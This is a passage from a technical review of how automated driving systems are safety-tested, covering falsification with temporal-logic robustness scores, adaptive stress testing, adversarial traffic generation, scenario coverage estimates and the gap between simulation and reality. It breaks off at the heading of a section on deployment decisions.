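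*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (2026) presents an efficient way to compute such worst cases. It enlarges the failure set by a margin $u$ and samples the variable that contributes most to the danger from just beyond the enlarged boundary. The relative error shrinks towards zero as the event becomes rarer. The method works with normally distributed variables and a convex failure set, in which any scenario between two failures is also a failure. The set is not convex if crashes happen at both extremes of one variable but not in between, so engineers still need to know each separate way of crashing in advance.

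## Searching for scenarios in which the system fails

Developers who want to repair a driving system need examples of its failures, and it matters little for this purpose how often each failure occurs in traffic. Falsification uses optimisation to search for a scenario in which the system breaks a stated requirement. Unlike rare-event sampling, it doesn't require the probability of each scenario. The search can try any gap, speed or weather that the engineers allow, and it succeeds if it finds a single violation. But if it finds 50 crashes in 1,000 runs, that 5% is not an estimate of the crash rate in traffic, because the search favours dangerous scenarios.

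### Scoring a requirement

An automatic search needs a precise requirement and a measure of how close each run came to breaking it. Signal temporal logic (STL) supplies both. An STL formula starts from conditions at a single moment, such as "the gap is more than 2 m", and joins them with "not", "and" and operators for time: always ($G$), eventually ($F$) and until ($U$). The requirement that the gap $g$ always exceeds 2 m during the first two seconds is

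$$\varphi=G_{[0,2]}\big(g(t)-2>0\big)$$

Each formula has a robustness score $\rho$, which is positive when the requirement holds and negative when the run breaks it. For a single condition the score is the margin, here $g(t)-2$. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "eventually" takes the largest score in its time interval. "Always" amounts to an "and" over every moment, so it takes the smallest:

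$$\rho(\varphi)=\min_{0\le t\le 2}\,\big(g(t)-2\big)$$

*ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, sets out these definitions in full.

In the cut-in example, suppose the other car enters 8 m ahead at 20 m/s, and the ego vehicle, at 25 m/s, reacts after 0.5 s and then brakes at 5 m/s².

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 8.0 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Gap minus 2 m | 6.0 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

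The score is 1.0 m. If the other car enters 6 m ahead instead, every gap shrinks by 2 m and the score is −1.0 m. The cars never touch, but the ego vehicle has broken the requirement.

Engineers can nest the operators, as in "whenever the gap falls below 2 m, it must exceed 2 m again within 1.5 s". The 6 m cut-in meets this weaker rule if the ego vehicle keeps braking, because the gap then stays below 2 m for only about 1.3 s. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) notes that STL can also describe sequences of events and periodic behaviour.

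A graded score guides the search by showing which changes to a scenario bring the system closer to failure. A pass or fail verdict doesn't distinguish a cut-in at 8 m from one at 80 m if the system passes both. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) argues for robustness scores for this reason, and works on versions that also reflect timing.

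### Minimising the score

Let $\theta$ be the adjustable parameters of a scenario, such as the gap and the other car's braking, and let $\xi(\theta)$ be the recorded run that results. Falsification solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \rho\big(\varphi,\xi(\theta)\big)$$

and can stop as soon as the score is negative. The simulator and the driving system usually form a black box, so the program learns the score of a scenario only by running it.

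Random search draws each $\theta$ without regard to earlier scores. If one in 10,000 permitted scenarios fails, it needs 10,000 runs on average to find a failure. It is easy to run in parallel and gives a baseline that any cleverer method should beat.

Evolutionary search keeps the scenarios with the lowest scores and recombines them. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a genetic algorithm in which a new scenario takes each parameter from one of two dangerous parents. Suppose one parent has a gap of 9 m and a front car that holds its speed, which scores 2.0 m with the same ego vehicle as before. The other has a gap of 13 m and a front car that brakes at 2 m/s², which scores about 2.6 m. A child with the 9 m gap and the braking car scores about −1.4 m, so the system fails this scenario although it passed both parents. The opposite child, with a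 13 m gap and no braking, scores 6 m and is discarded. Dangerous parents may not produce more dangerous children, and the method may take thousands of runs.

Bayesian optimisation uses more computation to choose each run. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict the score of an untested scenario, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. A common rule is to run the scenario with the lowest value of the predicted score minus twice its standard deviation. A scenario with a prediction of 2.0 m and a standard deviation of 1.5 m has a value of −1.0 m, so it runs before one with a prediction of 1.0 m and a standard deviation of 0.2 m, which has a value of 0.6 m. The method suits slow simulators and scenarios with few parameters. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*,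 note that adaptive searches of this type perform poorly when there are many parameters.

Yang and colleagues train a neural network to predict failures and draw tests from the states it marks as dangerous, except for a share $\varepsilon$ that comes from ordinary operation. They tried the method on two simulated multi-agent games and a walking robot, not on vehicles. In a pursuit game, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.5 cut the share of predicted failures that were real from 35% to 15%, but the network detected more of the real failures. The tests from ordinary operation guarantee full coverage of failure states, as Yang and colleagues claim, but only in the long run. If the network misses a failure that has a one-in-a-million probability in ordinary operation, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, finding it takes five million tests on average.

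### Adaptive stress testing

The lowest score often belongs to an absurd scenario. An oncoming car can nearly always cause a crash by swerving into the ego vehicle's lane at the last moment, as Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, observe. Adaptive stress testing (AST) therefore looks for the most likely route to a failure. A reinforcement learning agent plays the environment. At each step it chooses a disturbance $x$, such as a gust of wind or a movement by another road user, and receives the reward

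$$R(s,x)=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without one}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is zero or a positive bonus, $d$ is the distance by which the run missed a failure, and $p(x\mid s)$ is the probability of the disturbance $x$ in state $s$. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the agent receives more reward for likely routes. One disturbance with a probability of 1/1,000 lowers the reward by 6.9, while three with a probability of 1/50 each lower it by 11.7, because the three together are 125 times less likely. The gap between $R_E$ and $-d$ has to be large enough that the agent first finds a failure and only then makes it more probable.

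Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, which advises pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. They had it only as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so their agent controlled the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always replays the same encounter. Their algorithm is a form of Monte Carlo tree search:

1. Follow the tree of seeds tried so far. At each branching point, take the seed with the highest $Q+c\sqrt{\ln N/n}$, where $Q$ is the average total reward after that seed, $N$ counts visits to the branching point, $n$ counts uses of the seed and $c$ sets how much to explore. Now and then, add a new random seed.
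2. On reaching a state outside the tree, add it and finish the run with random seeds.
3. Update $Q$ for every seed on the path with the rewards that followed.
4. Repeat, and keep the run with the highest total reward.

The search used 2,000 runs for each of 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, in 18 of them. It also found one in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. Plain Monte Carlo simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time. The 18% is not an estimate of the risk of flying, because the starting positions were likely to lead to a near collision and many of the routes were extremely improbable. The individual cases were the useful result. In some three-aircraft encounters, for example, conflicting coordination messages led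 the system to give all three aircraft the same climb instruction. The developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it.

A variant runs two systems on the same seeds and rewards failures that occur in only one of them. Across 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only its predecessor, TCAS, failed. Lee and colleagues suggest using the same comparison for regression testing, with the previous version of the software as the baseline.

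*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to driving and replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found more likely failures with less computation. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), the agent moves pedestrians at a crossing while a car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model approaches. The penalty constants for a run without a collision are 10,000 and 1,000, far larger in magnitude than any plausible sum of log-probabilities. The paper also adds terms to the reward and draws on the RSS rules, which offer one way to distinguish crashes that the ego vehicle caused from those it did not.

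### Adversarial traffic from learned models

AST needs someone to supply the probabilities of disturbances. Models trained on recorded traffic can supply them implicitly. A diffusion model, for example, turns random noise into vehicle paths through a series of small corrections. Developers can steer each correction towards danger, so that the finished paths $\tau$ follow roughly the distribution

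$$q(\tau)\ \propto\ p(\tau)\,e^{-\lambda J(\tau)}$$

where $p$ is the learned distribution of ordinary traffic and $J$ is a cost that falls as another vehicle gets closer to hitting the ego vehicle. With $\lambda=0$ the model produces normal driving. A large $\lambda$ produces more crashes but can override everything the model has learned about how people drive.

*One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) uses this approach to control one hostile vehicle in the nuPlan simulator. The planner under test is a black box that reacts as the scene unfolds, so the collision is not scripted. Diffusion is slow because it takes many correction steps, which *RiskFlow* (2026) replaces with a single step.

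Language models mostly help decide what kind of danger to create. An earlier system, CTG++, derives the cost $J$ from a request in ordinary language. *KG-ASG* (2026) takes a similar approach with structured knowledge about collisions. It first selects a type of collision and the vehicles that should cause it, then generates their paths, which must be physically drivable, consistent with traffic rules and sensible in context.

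Physical plausibility is the easiest part to enforce. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) optimises the attacking car's acceleration and steering instead of its positions, so a model of vehicle motion turns every attack into a path a car could drive. Penalties keep the attacking car on the road, clear of other vehicles and within realistic limits. These constraints do not show that a human driver would behave that way. That depends on how realistic the traffic model is.

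Seyam and colleagues search for failures in SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, two end-to-end planners that work from camera images. Rendering one scene takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor, and a search needs around 60 attempts per attack. They therefore attack a faster substitute, made of the planner's own final layers and a small network that feeds them the true positions of road users. This cut the search for 50 scenes from an estimated 4,300 processor-hours to about 30. However, on ordinary recordings, 60% to 67% of the collisions the substitute predicted were real, and it missed almost half of the planner's collisions. Failures found on a substitute therefore have to be confirmed on the actual system. When the attacks were rendered and run on the real planners, SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26 of 50.

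### Unavoidable and duplicate crashes

A search that rewards collisions tends to produce ones that no driver could have prevented. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which other vehicles were to blame for 151 of 192 accidents generated by a tool called AV-Fuzzer, and for all 1,109 accidents in a test that gave surrounding cars random starting positions and constant speeds. Developers who tried to make the vehicle avoid such collisions would waste their effort or make it needlessly cautious.

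One way to exclude unavoidable crashes is to check that the ego vehicle could have escaped. Seyam and colleagues hold the attacker's path fixed and search for an ego path that clears it by at least 4 m after a one-second reaction delay. They rejected 15% of attacks because no such path existed. Because the check covers only the scene itself, it would also discard a crash that the ego vehicle could have prevented by slowing down before the scene began.

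Another remedy is to divide collisions by fault. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) tested a planner that holds its speed. The rate of collisions in which the ego vehicle was at fault rose from 8.00% in recorded traffic to 17.25% in adversarial scenes, while the rate of other collisions fell from 10.35% to 6.34%. The adversarial scenes therefore produced a larger share of informative crashes, although it is easy to cause a crash with a planner that never reacts. Some researchers now use language models to assign fault, but Li and colleagues warn that the results can differ from human judgement.

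In their own tests, Li and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating the hardest situation that the ego vehicle can still handle at junctions, merges and lane changes, given its acceleration and brakes, and testing around that point. They tested eight autopilots in simulation. At junctions with give-way signs, seven of them pulled out when they should have waited in 47.5% to 71.5% of test cases. These cases were deliberately difficult, but waiting would have been safe in all of them.

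Raw failure counts are also misleading when the same failure recurs. The tool DoppelTest produced 52 accidents in 330 scenarios, but Li and colleagues report that only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from these only in vehicles that did not affect the ego vehicle's decision. Seyam and colleagues address this repetition with a quality-diversity search. They divide attacks into a grid of 25 cells by approach angle and time gap at contact, and keep only the closest attack in each cell, so a new variant in the same cell replaces the old attack only if it is closer. The search produced six types of attack, including cut-ins and head-on approaches, although they did not prescribe any.

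The share of filled cells can measure coverage, but only of the dimensions that define the grid. A search could fill all 25 cells in clear weather without testing the effect of glare. Maps can leave similar gaps. Li and colleagues count only two roundabouts in the CARLA simulator's ten built-in maps, so a test with random routes will rarely visit one.

### When the search finds nothing

If engineers draw 1,000 cut-ins at random from the traffic distribution and none fails, they can put an upper bound on the failure rate. They cannot do this when an optimiser picks the cut-ins, because its choices depend on each other and do not follow the traffic distribution. Like a rare-event sampler, the optimiser may have missed a whole type of failure. Lee and colleagues say that when their own searches found no failure, either none was reachable or the algorithm missed it, and they cannot tell which.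 *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) likewise states that stress testing produces no guarantees, because it does not cover every possible scenario.

If a search finds no failures, extra assumptions can give an upper bound on the probability of failure. Suppose the gap is the only parameter, and engineers know that the score changes by at most 1 m for each metre of gap. They test every whole metre from 8 to 60 m, and the lowest score is 1.0 m. Any gap between 8 and 60 m lies within 0.5 m of a tested one, so its score is at least 0.5 m and the system meets the requirement throughout the range. If 0.1% of cut-ins in traffic fall outside the range, the probability of a violation in a cut-in is at most 0.1%. With six parameters and 50 values of each, testing every combination would take about 16 billion runs. The argument also requires a known limit on how abruptly the system's behaviour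 can change, which nobody has for a learned planner.

Li and colleagues found that a system that passes a hard test often does not pass every easier one, although Arief and colleagues assume something similar in their upper bounds on crash probability. All four of the end-to-end autopilots that Li and colleagues tested had safety failures in easier cases after passing harder ones, at rates of 1.7% to 7.3% of test cases in the affected scenario types. Among the four modular autopilots, only Apollo had such failures, in 3.9% of lane-change tests. Even irrelevant details can alter a decision. The autopilot LMDrive merged ahead of a car 35 m from the merge point, but waited when the researchers added a second car 10 m behind the first.

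### Training on the failures

Developers can use the scenarios they find as training data, provided each comes with an example of what the ego vehicle should have done. Seyam and colleagues used the escape path with the largest clearance. They retrained only the planning layers because both planners had detected the other vehicle in about 96% of their collisions. They then measured collision rates on NeuroNCAP, a separate benchmark that places the planner on a collision course in scenes reconstructed from real recordings. The rates for the retrained planners are averages over three training runs.

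| Extra training scenes (50 each) | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery from small deviations, no attacker | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted obstacles and oncoming cars | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Attacks not aimed at any planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks on the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks on this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Attacks aimed at the planner helped most, and collision rates in ordinary recorded traffic did not rise. Part of the advantage over scripted scenes comes from better examples of what to do. When the researchers added the same kind of escape path to DiffusionDrive's scripted scenes, its collision rate fell from 34.3% to 30.8%, still well above 19.2%.

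Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, obtained a similar result with a different method. They inserted threatening vehicles into reconstructions of ordinary drives and paired each with a swerving or braking response. Training the SparseDrive planner on 100 of these scenes reduced its collision rate on NeuroNCAP from 52.7% to 28.2%. A second planner, UniAD, improved only modestly on NeuroNCAP, despite large gains in open-loop evaluation. The SparseDrive figure may somewhat overstate the improvement, because Theocharous and colleagues selected the training checkpoint with the best closed-loop performance. SparseDrive's initial collision rate was 52.7% in their paper but 28.0% in Seyam and colleagues', so the absolute rates depend heavily on the test set-up.

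Both experiments show improvement on scenarios outside the training set, which is better evidence than rerunning the repaired cases. But the scenes in Seyam and colleagues' study have a single attacking vehicle and no pedestrians or cyclists, and head-on encounters remained the hardest category after retraining. The attacks were also specific to the planner before retraining, so a harder test would be to repeat the whole search on the retrained planner and check whether failures are rarer or just occur in different scenarios.

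## Where test scenarios come from and whether the simulator can be trusted

Rare-event simulation and falsification both depend on a set of scenarios, their frequencies in traffic, and a simulator that computes what happens in each scenario. Any gap or error in these inputs carries over into the results.

### Experts, crash reports and recorded traffic

Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, distinguish scenarios written by experts from those drawn from crash databases or recordings of everyday driving. An expert can describe something nobody has recorded, such as a lorry carrying traffic lights, but can only guess how often it happens. A crash report describes a situation that a human driver failed to handle. It does not show how many drivers got through the same situation unharmed, and it leaves out situations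 that confuse only software. Recordings of everyday driving show how often situations occur but contain very few crashes.

To turn recordings into tests, software first finds every instance of a manoeuvre, such as a cut-in. Engineers then describe cut-ins by a few parameters, such as the gap and the two speeds, and fit a distribution to each. A test is one set of values drawn from these distributions. *scenario.center* (2024) presents a database that does this for urban traffic. Other databases include Safety Pool, StreetWise and ADScene. Each tends to cover one region and use its own format, so the EU project SUNRISE developed a common interface for searching several at once.

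Recordings also show how often each scenario occurs per kilometre, its exposure $e_i$. Op den Camp and de Gelder use this to split the frequency in the usual risk sum into exposure and the crash probability $p_i$ from simulation, with severity $s_i$ as before:

$$R=\sum_i e_i\,p_i\,s_i$$

If a short-gap cut-in occurs once per 1,000 km and the vehicle crashes in one of 10,000 such cut-ins (invented figures), this scenario adds one crash per 10 million km. If the estimate of how often cut-ins occur is wrong by a factor of five, the crash rate will be wrong by the same factor.

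Exposure also affects which tests are worth running. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares running the same number of tests in each scenario category with drawing tests at random from traffic, and shows that neither is always better. Suppose there are 100 categories and 1,000 tests, and a fault makes the vehicle fail in a tenth of the scenarios in one category. Running ten tests per category gives a 65% chance of finding the fault. Random tests have only a 9.5% chance of finding it if that category makes up 0.1% of traffic, but are almost certain to find it if the category makes up 10%. A fault in the rarer category also matters less, because it causes a hundredth as many failures on the road as one in the more common category.

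### Scenario types nobody has seen

A scenario database can look complete just because its categories are broad. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) notes that a database with only two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", reaches full coverage almost at once. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) defines classes by which features are present. Three independent features give eight classes, so a recording that contains one class covers 12.5% of the total. Twenty features would give more than a million classes.

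The Good-Turing estimate addresses a more useful question, which is how likely the next observation is to be of a new type. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, gives the formula

$$\hat m=\frac{N_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $N_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once. With 12 such types in 100,000 observations, the estimate is 0.00012. To see why, take one observation out of the sample and check whether its type is new to the other 99,999. It is new only if the type occurred exactly once, which is true of 12 observations in 100,000.

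The formula assumes that observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and that the rule for sorting them into types is fixed. Real drives easily break the first assumption. A car that meets a carnival procession may record it 30 times in an afternoon, so the procession never counts as a type seen once. If all rare events came in such bursts, the estimate would be zero no matter how many types remained unseen. An estimate from Phoenix also does not apply to Boston. Even when the assumptions hold, 12 is a small count, and treating it as a Poisson variable gives a rough 95% range of 0.00006 to 0.00021.

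A new type is not necessarily dangerous, but 0.00012 is large compared with the crash probabilities developers want to establish. Unseen types would contribute less than one crash per million scenarios only if the vehicle crashed in fewer than one in 120 encounters with them. Types seen only a few times are also a concern, because engineers cannot test them thoroughly. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the estimate to all conditions observed fewer than a chosen number of times.

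*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) examines how much data is needed to include every category above a given frequency. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after people who buy packets until they have the whole set. For a single category that makes up one in 10,000 scenarios, 30,000 independent scenarios include it with 95% confidence. About 69,000 are enough to include all 50 such categories with the same confidence. Categories rarer than the chosen frequency may still be missing, and there may be many of them.

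In practice developers look at the results repeatedly and stop once the figure seems low enough, which makes them likely to stop at a luckily low moment. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, provide an upper bound that stays valid however often developers check it. It covers the probability that the next test reveals a new kind of failure. For each candidate value $u$ of that probability, the method runs an imaginary bet whose stake changes after every test by the factor

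$$1+\lambda(u-X)$$

where $X$ is 1 if the test reveals a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. If the true probability is $u$ or more, the bet cannot gain on average, so the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. When it does, developers can rule out $u$. With $u=0.0001$ and $\lambda=1$, this takes about 30,000 tests in a row without a new failure. The full method takes longer because it spreads the stake over many bet sizes and starting times. The researchers tried it on records of AI coding agents. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to them, but it does require independent tests from the conditions of use, or a known correction for the difference.

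Industry has not settled on any of these measures. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries. None described an established way to decide when scenarios are comprehensive or realistic enough. Seven of the nine were existing contacts of the researchers, so the interviews show what problems exist but not how common they are.

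### Replayed logs and learned traffic

The simplest way to simulate a recorded scene is to replay the log with new software in control of the ego vehicle. All other road users move as recorded, which is realistic only while the ego vehicle also behaves as it did in the recording. Suppose the ego vehicle held 25 m/s in the recording, with another car 20 m behind at the same speed. The new software brakes at 5 m/s² for one second and then holds 20 m/s. The replayed car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the ego vehicle 4.5 seconds after the braking began, although almost any real driver would have slowed down.

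Replay can also hide crashes. If a driver in the log stopped to let a pedestrian cross, the ego vehicle can pull out in front of that car in every replay without a collision. *Sim2Val*, a paper by the chipmaker NVIDIA (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), compares tests with non-reactive traffic against tests with reactive traffic on the nuPlan dataset. The correlation between the two was about 0.43 for how often the time to collision fell below one second at junctions, so the results with non-reactive traffic accounted for less than a fifth of the variance in the results with reactive traffic.

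Learned traffic agents react to other road users. A neural network takes the map and everyone's recent movements, and outputs a probability for each possible next movement. The simulator uses these probabilities to randomly select a movement for each road user, moves everyone, including the ego vehicle, and repeats the process. The agents' small errors can compound from one step to the next, as a learned driver's do.

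One way to score realism is to compare averages. *A simulation platform calibration method for automated vehicle evaluation* (2025) measures the relative error in average time headway (the time gap to the car in front), the distance at which drivers change lanes, and the frequency of cut-ins. But if half of real drivers keep a headway of one second and half keep three, a simulation in which everyone keeps two has no error in the average, even though it misses the close following that causes crashes. Comparing whole distributions avoids this problem. A common method is to simulate each recorded scene many times and calculate how probable the recorded speeds and distances are under the simulated ones. Most recorded driving is uneventful, though, so a simulated driver can score well even if it never makes the dangerous mistakes that real drivers sometimes make.

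*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) describes a stricter standard for Neural NDE, a learned traffic model. Its simulated traffic must match recorded traffic in crash rate, crash type, severity and near misses, as well as in speed, following distance and yielding. This standard is much closer to what a crash estimate requires, but it still mostly covers how human drivers interact with each other. People may react differently to a driverless car that hesitates when they expect it to go.

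### Generated sensor data and world models

An end-to-end driving model needs camera images, not a list of positions. Conventional simulators render these images from hand-built 3D scenes, while learned simulators reconstruct the scene from a recorded drive. In 3D Gaussian splatting, for example, the scene is a cloud of semi-transparent blobs, and an optimiser adjusts their positions, shapes and colours until the rendered images match the recorded ones. The simulator can then render the scene from positions the recording car never occupied.

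Luo and colleagues use an internal NVIDIA simulator of this general kind, which can render new camera views when the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path. Simulated and real drives had a correlation above 0.9 for both the closest distance to another vehicle and the average deviation from the lane centre. But the same driving policy produced both sets of drives, so the simulated car probably stayed near its recorded path most of the time, where reconstruction is easiest. A new planner that swerves would be a harder test of the simulator. Practitioners told Song and colleagues that splatting still has trouble with materials, reflections and objects that change shape.

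A generative world model dispenses with the explicit scene. It learns from video to predict the next observation $o_{t+1}$ from earlier ones and the vehicle's action $a_t$:

$$p(o_{t+1}\mid o_1,\dots,o_t,a_t)$$

Engineers can prompt a world model with text or an image, so it can produce scenes that no car has recorded. But nothing in this formula keeps objects solid. If a pedestrian fades away just before the car reaches the crossing, the run counts as safe. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, whose group includes a Waymo researcher, write in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) that these models still hallucinate and that accurate dynamics remain a major challenge. They call for paired tests to measure how well world-model results match real ones. One of Song and colleagues' interviewees saw growing investment in world models that could combine simulation,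 training and testing. If one model supplies both the training and the test scenes, its errors can go unnoticed, because the driving software will have learned to drive in the same simulated world.

### Comparing simulators with track and road tests

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of differences between simulation and reality. These differences can cause false alarms, which waste engineers' time, or false confidence, when the simulator fails to show a real fault. Some validation or measurement is reported in 94% of the studies, but only 61 studies use measures from more than one family, such as sensor data and vehicle behaviour together. A study may therefore show that simulated images look right without showing that the simulated car brakes in the same places as a real one. Even using several measures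 does not establish which differences change a test's result.

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) shows how much the match between simulation and reality can depend on the measure used. It compares two J-turns by a real vehicle, in which a reversing car spins round to face the other way, with 98 simulated ones. The real car peaked at 5.6 m/s and the simulated one at 12.8 m/s. Measures of the path's shape carried over directly between the two. The rate of turning did so only after division by speed, because a car travelling 2.3 times as fast on the same curve also turns 2.3 times as fast. Two slow runs in a car park provide little evidence of how tyres behave at the higher speed.

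A simulator's error in vehicle dynamics can sometimes be bounded. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives a bound that holds with a stated probability for every state and command in a given range, provided the error cannot change too abruptly between tested points. Small errors at each time step can still add up. If the simulated speed can be off by another 0.05 m/s every tenth of a second, the position can be off by about 1 m after two seconds, which is enough for a narrow miss in simulation to be a collision in reality.

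Where real tests are too expensive, researchers compare simulators with each other. *SimFusion* (2026) searches for failures partly in a fast, crude simulator, then reruns any failures in a detailed one. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reruns failures several times on simulators not used in the search, and in its strictest setting keeps only those that recur every time. Both checks remove false alarms, but they can't detect mistakes that the simulators share or recover failures that the original search missed because the scenario looked safe.

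Song and colleagues' interviewees said that how realistic a simulator must be depends on what is being tested. A simple simulator may be good enough for planning and control but useless for perception, where shadows, lighting and sensor behaviour matter and are costly to reproduce. Software-only simulation does not reproduce delays and hardware faults, so companies connect the vehicle's real computer to a simulated world or drive a real car among virtual traffic. Even then, the tested software may differ from what customers get. One interviewee noted that a neural network can behave differently after engineers compress it for the vehicle's computer. Another warned that critical scenarios from optimisers or generative models may not represent real driving, and a third said that realism is hard to judge for images and lidar data.

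### How simulator error limits a crash probability

Suppose engineers could run every scenario twice from identical starting conditions, once on the road and once in the simulator. Let $p_r$ and $p_s$ be the two crash probabilities, and $d$ the probability that the paired runs disagree on whether a crash occurs. The two crash probabilities can differ only because of pairs that disagree, so

$$|p_r-p_s|\le d$$

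If $d$ is at most 1 in 100,000 and the simulated crash probability $p_s$ is 1 in a million, the real probability can be anywhere from zero to 11 in a million, so the error can be ten times the estimate. Importance sampling and similar methods can estimate $p_s$ to any precision, but they don't narrow this range.

A value of $d$ that small is also hard to establish. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 matched runs without a disagreement. Engineers can reduce this number if they know where disagreements occur. If disagreements occur only in cut-ins with a gap below 6 m, and these make up one in 1,000 cut-ins, engineers need only show that the disagreement rate among them is below 1%, which takes about 300 matched runs without a disagreement. But this assumes that the simulator is accurate for all other cut-ins, which those 300 runs do not test.

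Zhao and colleagues propose a check that compares near-miss rates on the road and in simulation instead of comparing matched runs. Their illustration has 500 road scenarios with 17 near misses (3.4%) and 2,000 simulated ones with 45 (2.25%). The check requires 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but these data give only 83%. Doubling the simulated runs raises this to 91%, which still fails. Only an improved simulator, with 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%), passes, because more runs reduce random variation but not the simulator's bias.

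They then run 50,000 scenarios on the approved simulator, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.7% to 3.0% for the near-miss rate. This interval applies only to the simulator. The road estimate of 3.4% lies outside it, and the check allowed the two rates to differ by up to two percentage points. If engineers keep adjusting the simulator against the same 500 road scenarios, it may pass the check by luck. Even if the rates match, the failures may differ, for example if near misses occur at junctions on the road but during merges in simulation.

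The check does not work for crashes. If the probability of a crash is one in a million, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain none, so a simulator that never produces a crash would match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues accept that trust in a simulator must then rest partly on the quality of its physical models and development, and they leave the method for combining these with test results to future work.

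### Combining many simulated runs with few real ones

Luo and colleagues use real tests to correct the simulator's bias. For $n$ drives they have both a real result $F_i$ and a simulated one $G_i$, and for another $k$ scenarios only a simulated result $G'_j$. Their estimate of the real average is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(F_i-\beta G_i\big)+\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}G'_j$$

Take $\beta=1$ and invented figures. In the paired drives, the closest distance to another vehicle averages 10 m on the road and 11 m in simulation, so the simulator is 1 m too optimistic. If the extra simulations average 10.6 m, the corrected estimate is 9.6 m. A constant bias cancels out, and what matters is the correlation $\rho$ between real and simulated results. With the best $\beta$, the variance is

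$$\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

times that of the real tests alone. This method is known as control variates.

Badithela and colleagues use a close relative called prediction-powered inference, which they tested on robot arms that pick up and place objects.

| Test | Correlation | Paired real tests | Real tests saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at junctions, closest distance (Luo) | 0.995 | 138 | 83% |
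| Four-legged robot, speed error (Luo) | 0.07 | 200 | None |
| Robot arm, first policy (Badithela) | 0.72 | 60 | Over 25% |
| Robot arm, second policy (Badithela) | 0.59 | 60 | Over 20% |
| Same policy, easier starting positions (Badithela) | −0.05 | 60 | None |

In the first row, 138 paired drives and 781 extra simulations gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives would have. A simulator that does not predict real results cannot reduce the number of real drives needed, as the second and last rows show.

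Luo and colleagues calculate their confidence interval from a variance estimated on the same small sample, which Badithela and colleagues point out can be too low. When Badithela and colleagues tried control variates with one simulator standing in for reality, the intervals contained the true average less often as they added simulations. Their own interval contains the true average with the chosen probability for any number of tests. It requires a score with fixed limits (such as 0 to 1), scenarios drawn independently from the conditions of interest, and a random choice of which ones to run for real. Luo and colleagues also assume independent draws from the target conditions, but acknowledge that companies tend to collect the interesting drives instead.

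Both methods estimate averages, and a crash probability is the average of a score that is almost always zero. If none of 138 paired drives ends in a crash, on the road or in simulation, the sample contains no correlation for the methods to use. The stricter interval still works but is very wide. With 60 matched trials and no disagreement, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 5%, and more simulations cannot lower that limit. Lowering it to 1 in 100,000 would again require about 300,000 matched runs.

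## From evidence to a decision to deploy

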